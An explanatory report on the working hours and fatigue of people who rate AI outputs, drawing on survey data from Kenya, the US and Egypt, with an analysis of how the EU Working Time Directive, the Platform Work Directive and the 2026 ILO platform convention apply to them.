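# Working-time limits and fatigue among the people who rate AI training data

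## Who rates AI outputs and what hours they work

Companies pay raters to compare, score, label or correct AI outputs or the data used to train AI systems. Some studies call them annotators or data workers. Companies use their judgements to help shape how a chatbot answers questions and to help choose which version to release. Some raters work long hours or late at night. The European Union's Working Time Directive of 2003, a general law to protect workers' health, limits the average week to 48 hours, guarantees rest and restricts night work, but it isn't clear how far it covers raters. It is also unclear whether tired raters give worse labels, or whether a model trained on those labels is noticeably worse. The answers depend first on what raters do and when they work.

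### From a rater's screen to a trained model

The best-known use of ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) divide it into three stages. A developer first fine-tunes a language model on prompts paired with good responses. Raters then compare the model's outputs, and the developer uses their comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. Finally, the developer trains the language model further to write responses that score highly.

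In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, the researcher Lambert asks two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One writes neat rhyming couplets and the other something looser. A rater sees the two poems side by side and says which is better. The developer needs a person for this because the question has no right answer. The screen might offer five options, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, or eight options and no tie, as Anthropic's did for early Claude models, so that the rater has to lean one way. Developers usually discard most of that detail before training and keep only a preference label, which records which poem won.

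The developer trains the reward model on many such labels until it tends to give the winning response the higher score. Then the chatbot writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The goldfish label has only a tiny effect on the reward model, but the reward model scores a great deal of text that no person has read.

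Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference datasets open to researchers typically contain the prompt, the responses and the label, often a timestamp, and sometimes an unreliable rater ID. Time on task, breaks and workload are usually missing, so researchers usually can't tell whether a label came from the first hour of a shift or the tenth. Their paper offers a hypothesis about how raters' stress and attention might affect preference data, and they concede that there is little direct public evidence about people who do preference ranking.

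Companies also use human ratings to test models and products. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of American data workers by a union at Google's parent company (AWU-CWA) and a nonprofit (TechEquity), includes an account by Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google through the contractor Telus. Gill sees the results of two versions of the search algorithm side by side and ranks them. Other raters try to provoke a model into harmful or false answers before its release. Bad ratings in these tests don't directly train a model, but they can lead a company to ship the wrong version. Testing by human preference has also become a business. Lambert reports that Arena, which runs a public site for comparing models, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, about eight months after it began selling tests to companies.

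### What people still rate in 2026

Developers now get much of their training signal without human raters. Lambert explains that in mathematics, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and mark the correct one as better. For instruction-following, a developer can ask a model to describe the ocean in lowercase letters, ask again without that condition, and use a few lines of code to select the lowercase answer. Developers can also use models to judge other models' answers.

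Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, an article for The Verge and New York Magazine that 科技迷M (2026) published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. According to Dzieza, models could learn programming by trial and error because code either runs or doesn't, but no objective test exists for a good financial analysis or a good advertisement. AI companies responded by paying professionals to build such tests. Some write rubrics, which are detailed checklists of what a good response must contain. Others review the rubrics, grade chatbot answers against them, or write the ideal answer. A mistake in a rubric can presumably do more damage than a mistaken preference label, because the rubric applies to every response graded with it.

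There is still plenty of human work, and a growing part of it is specialised. Mercor, the broker at the centre of Dzieza's article, says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate.

### Three working arrangements

Outsourcing firms hire raters as employees, who usually work shifts under a human manager. According to Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026), Sama, which has its headquarters in San Francisco and a large office in Nairobi, has contracted with Meta and OpenAI. Fairwork (2025), a project that scores such firms on their treatment of workers, describes data workers both in delivery centres and at home. These jobs offer little security. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) found that 15 of 63 respondents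 had contracts of under three months and another seven had no contract at all. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), former moderators in Nairobi described being "on the bench", which meant going months without pay while on call. They also said that software scores for speed and accuracy affected their shift schedules.

Platform contractors take tasks from a website when they are available, with no assigned shifts or guaranteed work. Pulitzer Center (2025) found that the platform Mindrift advertised more than 5,770 jobs between mid-March and mid-July 2025, while many people who had already signed up had no tasks on their dashboards for weeks or months.

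Professionals paid by the hour write and apply the rubrics for rating AI outputs. Brokers such as Mercor and Surge recruit lawyers, bankers, coders and journalists for this work, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Each project has a manager and a deadline, and Mercor also uses monitoring software.

Jobs don't always fit these categories. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's American sample, 36% are full-time employees, 45% part-time employees and 19% independent contractors (elsewhere they put the contractors at 23%). Yet many of the employees work from home and choose their own hours. One Telus worker in Virginia sets their own schedule and still works eight hours a day. Workers' legal rights to rest depend heavily on their employment status.

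### How long raters work

Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform. It can come from time on task (hours of the same work), lost sleep, or the time of day, since someone rating at 4 a.m. is working when the body is set for sleep. Distress at violent or sexual material is a separate problem, though it can make a rater lose sleep. Most available figures on raters' hours are daily or weekly totals, which are only a rough guide to any of the three sources of fatigue.

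Five recent surveys give such totals. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) used a ten-question form sent through a messaging channel run by a Kenyan data workers' collective. Pidoux and colleagues worked with the African Content Moderators Union, which sent the questionnaire to its network. Five of the eight authors belong to the union. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) gives preliminary results of a survey with Kenya's Data Labelers Association. More than 1,000 people had just lost their jobs because of Meta's break with Sama. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks and interviewed 15 of them. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) covers people who find tasks on online platforms.

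| Survey | Who answered | Hours they reported |
|---|---|---|
| *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* | 134 data workers in Kenya, December 2025 | 65 work 40–60 hours a week; 5 work more than 60 |
| Pidoux and colleagues | 81 people, nearly all content moderators, mostly in Kenya | 38 of 62 worked more than 8 hours a day |
| WageIndicator | 57 data workers in Kenya, 2026 | Some men had 229 paid hours in a month |
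| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 data workers in the US, April–July 2025 | Median of 29 paid hours a week |
| *Data Work in Egypt* | At least 683 platform workers in Egypt | Average of 12.3 hours a week on platforms |

These are all workers' own estimates. Workers' organisations helped to recruit for the Kenyan and American surveys, and people with a grievance are probably more likely to answer. The Kenyan numbers suggest that full-time hours or more are common there, but they don't show how many people exceed the 48-hour limit, because the band of 40 to 60 hours straddles it. Only the five people above 60 hours are certainly over. The 229-hour month works out at about 53 hours a week. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 67 of the 81 respondents were out of work and describing past jobs, and only three had worked purely as labellers, so it is really evidence about a related job, often at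 the same firms. Some of the long days reported there were contractual, as 27 of 61 respondents had signed up for more than eight hours.

Some individuals have reported much longer days. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, spoke of 20-hour days in Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), and again to WageIndicator, this time as something heard from others. Both articles therefore rely on the same witness. Twenty hours a day, six days a week, would be about 520 hours a month, more than double the 229 that WageIndicator reports. Unpaid work might explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it. Short runs of 16-hour days are more plausible. One of Dzieza's interviewees recalled working several in a row to produce files for a simulated company, which other workers would then use to test a model.

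Companies hold better records. Mercor's monitoring software, Insightful, logs working time to the second. But even these logs probably understate the hours worked. According to 科技迷M's translation, a screenwriter whom Dzieza calls Chris switched the software off while reading instructions in order to look faster. When a task overran its allotted time, Chris turned off the timer and kept working unpaid. Similarly, a Telus rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that spending ten minutes on a task with a five-minute estimate earns five minutes' pay.

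### Waiting, nights and second jobs

Paid hours also leave out the time raters spend waiting. In the American survey, 66% of respondents wait at their computers for at least three hours a week and 26% for more than eight, while only 30% get paid for it. Adding eight hours to the median paid week gives 37, which is still no more than an ordinary full-time job. The bigger problem is that waiting cuts into rest and makes sleep hard to plan. Katya, another of Dzieza's interviewees, got an offer from Mercor with an onboarding call 45 minutes after signing, at half past six on a Sunday evening. She took it and worked until she had to sleep. On her project, managers would announce new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone dropped what they were doing to get some before the tasks ran out. Someone who has been up since morning hoping for work may already be tired when they start rating.

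Night work is the least documented part of this topic. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's task platform MTurk, described leaving the computer on overnight and starting at 3 a.m. when good jobs appeared, but Pawloski was competing for tasks rather than working a night shift. An outsourcing firm could in principle match its shifts to an American client's working hours. Nairobi is seven or eight hours ahead of New York, so a nine-to-five day in New York runs from 4 or 5 p.m. to midnight or 1 a.m. in Kenya. But labelling centres may not keep call-centre hours, because a batch of labels, unlike a phone call, can usually wait until the next day. The December 2025 questionnaire in Kenya had no question about time of day, and Pidoux and colleagues report how long people worked but not when. None of the five surveys covers India or the Philippines, which also supply a lot of this labour.

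There is better evidence about second jobs. In the American survey, 37% of respondents have one other job and 18% have two or more. Michael Geoffrey Asia told Koebler about annotating pornography in Kenya for eight hours straight and then starting a second job, writing messages to strangers as the human behind an AI sex bot. Asia developed insomnia after months of this, though the material may have contributed as much as the hours. Oskarina Fuentes, whom Dawn's report quotes, works for five labelling platforms from home in Medellín. Bianet describes better-paid workers who have full-time jobs and train AI in their off-hours. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* mentions a survey of more than 5,000 data workers on platforms in Europe, some of whom also care for relatives. The Egyptian average of 12.3 hours may not be all the work those workers do, since three in four depend on the platforms to pay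 their bills. A firm that capped its own shifts would see only the hours a rater worked for it.

Raters also work under time pressure. In the American survey, 69% of respondents have to meet average estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of those say the estimates are often too short for accurate work. A former worker for the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. A retail specialist at Mercor saw the time allowed for a task fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, and started asking chatbots for help, which the company forbids. Even a well-rested rater might give bad labels under those conditions, and errors caused by rushing could easily be blamed on fatigue.

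## What the Working Time Directive requires

*Directive 2003/88/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003), commonly called the Working Time Directive, requires each European Union member state to write minimum standards into its own law and allows it to set stricter ones. A rater with a complaint will therefore usually rely on national law.

The Directive's purpose is health and safety. It defines adequate rest as regular rest periods long enough to keep tired workers from injuring themselves or others, or damaging their own health. It has no rule about work quality, so any improvement in preference labels would be a side effect of its limits.

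### Rest, breaks and leave

Every worker has a right to 11 consecutive hours of rest in each 24-hour period, which leaves at most 13 hours for work. The rule applies to each day separately, so a quiet week doesn't make up for rest missed earlier. One of the raters in the previous section worked several 16-hour days in a row, which left only eight hours off each day.

If the working day is longer than six hours, the worker also has a right to a break. The Directive sets no minimum length for the break and leaves the details to collective agreements or, if there are none, to national law.

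Workers must have 35 uninterrupted hours off in each seven-day period, made up of 24 hours plus the daily 11. Member states can reduce this to 24 hours where technical or organisational conditions justify it, and they can calculate weekly rest over two weeks instead of one. They must also guarantee at least four weeks of paid leave a year. An employer can pay a worker in place of that leave only when the job ends.

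### The 48-hour average

The best-known limit is an average of 48 hours a week, including overtime. Member states can let employers calculate that average over a reference period of up to four months.

Suppose a rating firm has a large project followed by a quiet spell. A rater works ten 60-hour weeks and then seven 30-hour weeks:

- 10 × 60 + 7 × 30 = 810 hours
- 810 ÷ 17 = 47.6 hours a week

The firm has complied with the 48-hour rule, even though the rater worked more than 55 hours a week for ten weeks in a row. Health researchers usually classify a week of 55 hours or more as long. Likewise, the 229-hour month that some Kenyan men reported would be lawful in the EU if they averaged about 46 hours a week over the other three months.

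The rest rules separately limit the hours in any single week. One full day off leaves six days of at most 13 hours, so the maximum is 6 × 13 = 78 hours, before subtracting breaks. Where a state counts weekly rest over two weeks, an employer could put both rest days at the end of the fortnight, so the first week could reach 7 × 13 = 91 hours.

Periods of paid leave and sick leave don't count towards the average, so a firm can't use a holiday to offset a run of long weeks. But the reference period can be extended from four months to six for certain activities or under a collective agreement, and member states can allow collective agreements to extend it to twelve where there are objective, technical or organisational reasons. Over a twelve-month period with four weeks' leave, a rater could work 60 hours a week for 28 weeks and 30 hours a week for the other 20, and still average 47.5 hours.

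Averaging weekly hours makes sense for a business with uneven demand, and it does limit the total. But the average is a poor guide to how tired someone is at a given moment. A rater in the ninth 60-hour week hasn't yet had the short weeks that will bring the average down, and the labels from that week still go into the training data.

### Who counts as a night worker

Each member state defines its own night time, which must last at least seven hours and include the hours from midnight to 5 a.m. A night worker is someone who normally works at least three hours of the working day during that time. States can also include people who do a certain share of their annual hours at night.

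Whether a rater counts as a night worker can depend on when night time starts under national law. A nine-to-five day in San Francisco runs from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. in Central European Time. A rater who keeps those hours works three hours of night time in a country where it starts at 11 p.m., and so is a night worker. Where it starts at midnight, the same rater works only two hours of night time and may get none of the protections for night workers.

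Night workers' normal hours mustn't exceed an average of eight in any 24-hour period. The Directive sets no maximum for the reference period over which hours are averaged. Each state can set its length after consulting employers and unions, or collective agreements can. The weekly 24-hour rest is excluded from the calculation, so a regular week's hours are averaged over six days rather than seven. It isn't clear whether "normal hours" include occasional overtime, although the preamble mentions limiting night work "including overtime".

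There is also an absolute limit for night workers whose work involves special hazards or heavy physical or mental strain. They can't work more than eight hours in any 24-hour period in which they do night work. Here are four rotas for a rater who works the same nights every week:

| Weekly rota | Average over six days | Eight-hour average | Absolute eight-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five nights of 8 hours | 40 ÷ 6 = 6.7 | Met | Met |
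| Five nights of 9 hours | 45 ÷ 6 = 7.5 | Met | Broken every night |
| Four nights of 12 hours | 48 ÷ 6 = 8.0 | Met | Broken every night |
| Six nights of 9 hours | 54 ÷ 6 = 9.0 | Broken | Broken every night |

A rater who works four 12-hour nights a week works exactly 48 hours, with 12 hours off between shifts and three days off a week. This rota meets every general limit in the Directive and is unlawful only if the work counts as hazardous or as a heavy strain.

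The absolute limit also covers daytime hours worked in the same 24 hours as a night shift. A rater who works from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m., rests for 11 hours and starts again at 1 p.m. has had the required daily rest. But between 6 p.m. on the first day and 6 p.m. on the second, this rater works 13 hours, five over the limit.

### Is rating a heavy mental strain?

National law, national practice or collective agreements define heavy mental strain, and the definition must take account of the particular effects and hazards of night work. The Directive gives no examples. A rater who labels violent footage at night probably has a stronger case than one who compares poems, though comparing poems might also be exhausting by the eighth hour. If the national definition doesn't cover a night rater's job, only the limit on average night-work hours applies, not the stricter one for heavy mental strain.

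Night workers also have a right to a free, confidential health assessment before they start and at regular intervals afterwards. If they have health problems recognised as connected with night work, the employer must move them to suitable day work "whenever possible". A firm whose only contract is for overnight labelling may have no day work to offer.

The directive requires employers who regularly use night workers to report this to the authorities on request. An EU labour inspectorate could therefore find out a good deal about raters' night work by asking, which might help researchers.

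### The opt-out

A member state can choose not to apply the 48-hour limit to workers who individually agree to exceed it. The employer must get this agreement first, must not penalise anyone who refuses, and must keep up-to-date records of everyone who works the longer hours. The authorities can inspect those records and restrict the hours on health or safety grounds. In *Pfeiffer* (2004), a case about German ambulance workers, the EU's Court of Justice held that consent must be individual and explicit, so a contract clause that merely refers to a collective agreement isn't enough.

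The opt-out removes only the 48-hour limit on average weekly hours. The rules on daily rest, weekly rest and night work still apply. Without the limit on the average, an employer could schedule the 78-hour week every week instead of occasionally. Over 17 weeks that would come to 1,326 hours, compared with 816 under the 48-hour rule.

Britain secured the opt-out during the 1993 negotiations over the original directive. Its supporters argue that adults should be free to earn more by working more, and that employers need a way to cover shortages and peaks in demand. Hospitals have a more specific reason to want it. The Court counts the time doctors spend on call in the building as working time, so they reach the 48-hour limit quickly. Some states therefore allow the opt-out only in jobs with a lot of on-call time, while others allow it in any job.

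Opponents of the opt-out, including most trade unions, argue that consent means little when the person offering the job also presents the form, and that long hours endanger workers' health whether or not they agreed to them. In December 2008 the European Parliament voted to abolish the opt-out within three years, but national governments refused, and talks collapsed in April 2009.

For raters, the most important question is probably whether they can refuse extra hours without losing anything. A banker who writes rubrics alongside another job can do so fairly easily, but a data worker at an outsourcing firm on a contract of under three months has much more to lose. The ban on penalties would be hard to enforce in the data worker's case, because the firm can let the contract lapse without giving a reason.

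Another objection, which has less force in most jobs, is that if tired raters do give worse labels, this also harms the developer and the people who use the model, and a rater can't consent on their behalf. The developer therefore has a reason to limit hours even where every rater has agreed in writing to work longer.

### Exceptions for particular kinds of work

Some exceptions depend on the job rather than the worker's consent. States can exempt people from the rest rules, the weekly limit and the night limits if the nature of their work means that their hours aren't measured or fixed in advance, or that they can set their own hours. The Directive's examples are senior managers, family workers and people who officiate at religious ceremonies.

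The Court read this exception narrowly in *Hälvä* (2017), which concerned relief parents in Finnish children's homes. They had a good deal of freedom during their shifts, but the Court required that the freedom extend to their working time as a whole. A rater who can choose when to start but has to complete 40 hours on a timer doesn't obviously have that freedom. A company that times its raters with monitoring software also could not easily argue that their working time isn't measured.

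Other exceptions cover activities that need continuity of service or production, including work in hospitals, airports, the press, and research and development. An AI company might try to invoke the research and development exception, but labelling can usually stop at night and resume in the morning, so the need for continuity would be hard to show. Employers could also point to the exception for foreseeable surges in activity. The Directive introduces its examples of agriculture, tourism and postal services with the word "particularly", so the list isn't closed, and a rush of ratings before a model's release is foreseeable.

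These exceptions can relax the rest rules and the limits on night work, but not the 48-hour average. The worker must normally get equivalent rest later. Collective agreements can relax the same rules on the same condition. No exception applies to the four weeks' leave.

### Recording and adding up the hours

These limits are of little use unless employers record working hours. The Spanish union CCOO sued Deutsche Bank's Spanish subsidiary to make it record its staff's daily hours. The bank argued that Spanish law required it to record only overtime. According to figures before the court, 53.7% of overtime hours in Spain went unrecorded. The Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the union (*Member States must require employers to set up a system*, 2019), reasoning that without a record of the whole day, there is no reliable way to tell which hours are overtime or whether a worker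 has had enough rest. Member states must therefore require employers to set up an "objective, reliable and accessible" system that measures each worker's daily hours, though the states can choose its form and adapt it to the sector or the size of the firm.

Rating companies already have much of the technology to record working time, but even a precise log is wrong if people switch off the timer to look faster, as the screenwriter Chris did. In the EU, an employer who knew about this would struggle to call its system reliable, as would one that recorded each task's estimated time instead of the time it took.

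Many raters have more than one job, which makes their hours harder to add up. The leading case on this is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Academia de Studii Economice din Bucureşti* (2021). A Bucharest university employed experts for eight hours a day and paid them for further hours on projects, sometimes on the same day. A funding body refused to cover about €2,800 of their salaries because their combined hours were too long. The university argued, in effect, that each contract had its own daily limit.

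The Court disagreed and held that the 11 hours' rest applies to all of a worker's contracts with one employer taken together. The right belongs to "every worker", and hours that count as rest under one contract could be hours of work under another. So a firm that employs someone for eight hours of content moderation a day can add at most five hours of labelling under a second contract, or four in Romania, where the labour code requires 12 hours' rest between working days.

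The Court didn't decide what happens when the contracts are with different employers, or how the weekly limit applies to several contracts. Henderson (2021), in *UK employers cannot avoid rest break requirements by splitting work between contracts*, points out that the Court's arguments only partly apply to workers with different employers. These workers get just as tired, but the Court was also worried about employers pressing staff to split their work between contracts, and that danger doesn't arise when people choose to work for several companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, issued guidance on interpreting the Directive in 2023, according to EUR-Lex's *Organisation of working time*. The guidance favours counting hours per worker as far as possible, but isn't binding.

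This is a large gap for raters. Even if the limit applied to all of a rater's jobs combined, an employer would have to ask about the other jobs, and a rater who needed the money might not answer truthfully.

### Does waiting for a task count?

The Directive classifies all time as either working time or rest, so an hour that a rater spends waiting for tasks must count as one or the other.

Waiting time fairly clearly counts as working time when the rater has to spend it at the workplace. In *Jaeger* (2003), the Court counted all the time that a hospital doctor in Kiel spent on call in the building, including time asleep in a bed the hospital provided. The same reasoning covers an employee who sits in a labelling centre waiting for tasks.

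Whether waiting at home counts as working time depends on how tightly the employer restricts the worker. In *Matzak* (2018), a Belgian volunteer firefighter had to stay at home and be able to reach the station within eight minutes, and the Court counted this as working time. *Radiotelevizija Slovenija* (2021) established that standby counts in full if the constraints on workers very significantly affect their ability to use the time for their own interests. The required response time and the frequency of calls both matter. Later that year, the Court considered the case of a part-time firefighter in Dublin who had to arrive within ten minutes but could skip a quarter of the call-outs and drive a taxi while on standby. His standby probably wasn't working time, though the Court left the final assessment to the Irish tribunal.

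An employed rater who must open a task within five minutes of an alert, or face discipline, seems to be in much the same position as the Belgian firefighter. The case is stronger if the alerts come every 20 minutes. But the Mercor workers rushed to get new tasks because the tasks would run out. The Court considers constraints imposed by the employer, the law or a collective agreement, and fear of missing paid work may not be one. A rater would have a better argument if the company gave fewer tasks to people who ignored its messages.

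Whether waiting counts as working time can determine whether a week is lawful. A rater who works 45 hours and waits for eight is under the 48-hour limit if the waiting doesn't count, but over it, at 53 hours, if it does. Even if the waiting counts, the rater may not be paid for it, because the Directive doesn't generally deal with wages, apart from holiday pay.

### The pace of work

The limits described so far are the same for easy and hard work. Suppose a firm cuts its shifts from ten hours to eight and the time allowed for each comparison from six minutes to 4.8. Its raters still complete 100 comparisons a day. They have more time to sleep but have to judge faster, and the Directive sets no limit on the pace.

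Article 13 comes closest to describing rating work, in which people make similar judgements all day against an estimated time. It requires an employer who organises work in a certain pattern to take account of the principle of adapting work to the worker, in particular to relieve monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate, and it specifically mentions breaks. But a duty to "take account" is weak. The article sets no maximum number of tasks and no minimum time for each one, so a labour inspector would find it hard to say exactly when an employer had broken the rule.

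An older law, the Display Screen Equipment Directive of 1990, requires employers to plan the day so that breaks or changes of activity periodically interrupt screen work. The change has to reduce the screen workload, so moving a rater from comparing answers to writing rubrics on the same computer wouldn't qualify. Employers must also check whether workstations could harm eyesight or cause physical problems or mental stress, and they can't use software to check the quantity or quality of people's work without the workers' knowledge. The rule on breaks is more useful to raters than the Working Time Directive's because it applies even to days of under six hours, but it doesn't specify how often breaks should happen or how long they should last.

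A 1989 framework directive also gives employers a general duty to prevent risks to workers' health. According to *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, this duty covers psychosocial risks such as excessive workload only indirectly and by interpretation. National laws differ widely. Belgium, Sweden and Finland have statutory rules on these risks, while Ireland relies on non-binding guidance.

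The problem extends well beyond raters. EPRS cites a 2025 survey in which 48% of workers reported that digital tools set the speed or pace of their work. In *Burnout*, Erne (2026) reports that the share of European workers exposed to high work intensity rose from 27% in 2015 to around 40% in 2021. Data protection law doesn't solve the problem either. Outlier's five-minute grading tasks could easily pass a privacy audit because, as Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, a system can handle personal data lawfully while setting unreasonable targets.

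### Proposals for new rules

On 6 October 2026 the European Parliament voted 413 to 210, with 29 abstentions, to ask the Commission for binding rules on psychosocial risks. The Brussels Times' *MEPs urge EU executive to protect workers from psychosocial risks* (2026) lists the main requests. Employers would have to regularly assess risks such as excessive workload and high work intensity, and adopt plans to deal with them. They would also have to assess automated monitoring separately before introducing it, and ensure that management software doesn't overburden people. A rating company might then have to justify its time estimates before imposing them.

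The vote doesn't create any of these duties. The Commission has three months to reply, and it can refuse if it explains why. Parliament also softened the text before adopting it. Williams Jimenez (2026), in *Parliament Has Spoken*, notes that the final version asks for an impact assessment before any proposal and drops a presumption that workers' health problems are work-related. Employers' organisations had opposed a new directive altogether. They argue that existing law, with better enforcement and guidance, is enough, and that mandatory plans and reports would add costs without good evidence that they improve mental health. Their objection about evidence is reasonable, and employers could easily write the required plans and change little else. But better enforcement can't help raters much if the existing rules don't define an unreasonable pace.

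The Commission could respond through the Quality Jobs Act, a proposed law on working conditions. It consulted unions and employers twice, and the second round ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) sets out five areas:

- algorithmic management and AI at work
- health and safety
- subcontracting
- the digital and green transitions
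- enforcement and the role of unions and employers

The limits on weekly hours and daily rest aren't on the list, so the 48-hour average and the opt-out will probably stay as they are. Several of the listed areas could still affect raters. Pape (2026) writes in *Towards a quality jobs act* that the Commission is considering extending its workplace rules beyond the employer's premises, which would matter to people who rate from home. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* reports that the Commission is also revising the screen-work directive to suit remote and hybrid work, which would be an obvious opportunity to set numerical requirements for breaks. New rules on subcontracting might reach AI developers that get their labels through outsourcing firms, although the unions pressing hardest for such rules represent other industries. EFBWW, a federation of building workers' unions, and its counterparts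 in food and transport brought 800 workers to a rally in Brussels on 1 December to demand limits on subcontracting.

The Commission had hoped to adopt the Act in early December. According to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), it is now due on 15 December, and unions are already asking the Commission to rework it. The Commission's version will be only a proposal. Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text, and if it is a directive, each state will need time to write it into national law.

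## Which raters the limits protect

Whatever comes of the Quality Jobs Act, EU limits on working hours will protect only people who count as workers and work in the EU, which excludes many raters. Platforms usually treat raters as independent contractors, and a lot of rating for European and American companies is done in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines.

### Who counts as a worker

The Working Time Directive doesn't define "worker", but under the Court of Justice's case law, a worker is someone who performs services for another person, under that person's direction, for a certain period and in return for pay. This definition is the same in every member state and depends on how the job works in practice rather than on what the contract calls it. In 2010 the Court applied the definition to casual staff at French holiday camps, whom French law had left without a right to daily rest.

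The closest case to platform rating is *B v Yodel* (2020), about a courier who delivered parcels for Yodel, a British company, under a contract for the self-employed. According to the law firm Birketts' *Employment and immigration law update*, Yodel didn't have to offer its couriers any work, and they could turn down jobs and work for other delivery firms. They could also send a substitute, though Yodel could veto anyone without the right skills. An employment tribunal in Watford asked the Court whether such a person could still be a worker.

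The Court replied that the Directive doesn't cover a self-employed contractor who has four freedoms, which DLA Piper and the law-journal note *ECJ 22 April 2020, case C-692/19 (Yodel Delivery Network)* both describe:

- to use subcontractors or substitutes
- to accept or refuse tasks
- to work for other companies
- to fix their own hours

This holds only if the contractor's independence does not appear fictitious and no one can show that the company is really in charge.

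The order puts someone with all four freedoms outside the Directive, but it doesn't settle the status of someone with only three. For that person, a national court has to apply the ordinary test of who directs the work.

Some labour lawyers think the Court's order matters even less than that. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice's decision on employment status* argues that the order depended on unusual facts, departed from the Court's earlier case law and has limited value as a precedent because it wasn't a full judgment. Aloisi (2020) criticises the British tribunal's approach as formalistic. The point about unusual facts is persuasive, but the one about precedent is weaker because the Court issues this kind of order when it thinks the answer is already clear.

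### Three raters

An employee of an outsourcing firm in Lisbon is plainly a worker, because the firm sets the shifts, supervises the work and pays a wage. The limits apply even if the rater works part-time, from home or on a one-month contract, and an American client's deadline doesn't change them.

A contractor in Warsaw who rates for an online platform and may skip any task is a harder case. This rater can probably work for competitors and choose when to log in. But platforms commonly test raters individually and check their identity, so raters can rarely send a substitute, and Mercor forbids even help from a chatbot. *Yodel* therefore doesn't settle the question. A court would have to look at the monitoring software, the time allowed for each task and whether a rater who declines work is offered less later.

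Germany's Federal Labour Court decided a similar case in December 2020. A man took small jobs through an app, such as photographing product displays in shops. He could refuse any of them, but the app let him take on more jobs at once as he completed more, and he did almost 3,000 in eleven months. The court held that he was an employee, partly because this system gave him an incentive to keep working. A rating platform that reserves its best tasks for people who accept most offers works similarly.

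An employee in Nairobi or Manila would easily pass the EU test for a worker, but gets none of the EU's protection. The Directive takes effect through member states' laws, and an employee's rights normally depend on the law of the country where they work. This is true even if the client is in Paris or Europeans will use the model.

### A presumption of employment

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, should make cases like the Warsaw contractor's easier to win. It covers work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. Its preamble mentions microwork platforms, which divide small computer tasks such as tagging among a crowd. A platform must organise the work and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them, so a site that only displays job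 advertisements doesn't count.

A rater who claims to be an employee first has to point to facts indicating that the platform directs and controls the work. The law then presumes employment, and the platform has to prove otherwise. This matters because the platform holds most of the evidence, including the algorithms that allocate tasks. If the platform can't disprove employment, the rater gets an employee's rights, including those under the Working Time Directive.

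The presumption doesn't reclassify anyone automatically, and it covers only the period from 2 December 2026. It may also vary by country. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* explains that earlier drafts contained a single EU-wide presumption, but the final version leaves each state to create one that fits its own concept of employment.

A rater who wins a claim to worker status might still not get every limit. A rater with real control over their hours could fall under the Working Time Directive's exception for people who set their own, and so lose the 48-hour cap on the average working week and the rules on rest and night work. The raters with most to gain are those whose contracts give them freedom over their hours that they mostly lack in practice.

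Platforms must also assess whether their automated systems endanger employees' health, and must not use those systems to put undue pressure on employees. These rules come closer to regulating the pace of work than anything in the Working Time Directive. Genuinely self-employed raters have rights over their data and to explanations of automated decisions, but not these health and safety rights.

Only four EU member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Haász (2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only three, leaving out Lithuania, and found that eight countries, including Germany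 and Denmark, hadn't published a draft.

The Court can fine states for such delays, but a directive doesn't directly impose duties on private companies. Until Germany passes its law, a rater there can't use the new presumption against a platform and has to argue from existing employment law, as the man with the photography app did.

### The new ILO treaty

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted a treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. Delegates representing governments, employers and workers voted 406 to 8 in favour, with 36 abstentions. According to HRD's *Gig workers win landmark global labour protections in ILO treaty*, the United States was among those against.

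The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026), or Convention No. 193, covers people who do online or location-based work, regardless of their employment status. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the activities the convention addresses. A country can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where there are special problems, but it must first consult employers and workers, and it must explain its reasons.

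None of the Convention's 33 articles limits working hours, guarantees rest or restricts night work. The closest provision is Article 4, which requires countries to take appropriate measures to prevent accidents, diseases and other injuries to health arising from platform work. A government could meet that duty by capping hours, even for the self-employed, but it could also meet it with much weaker measures.

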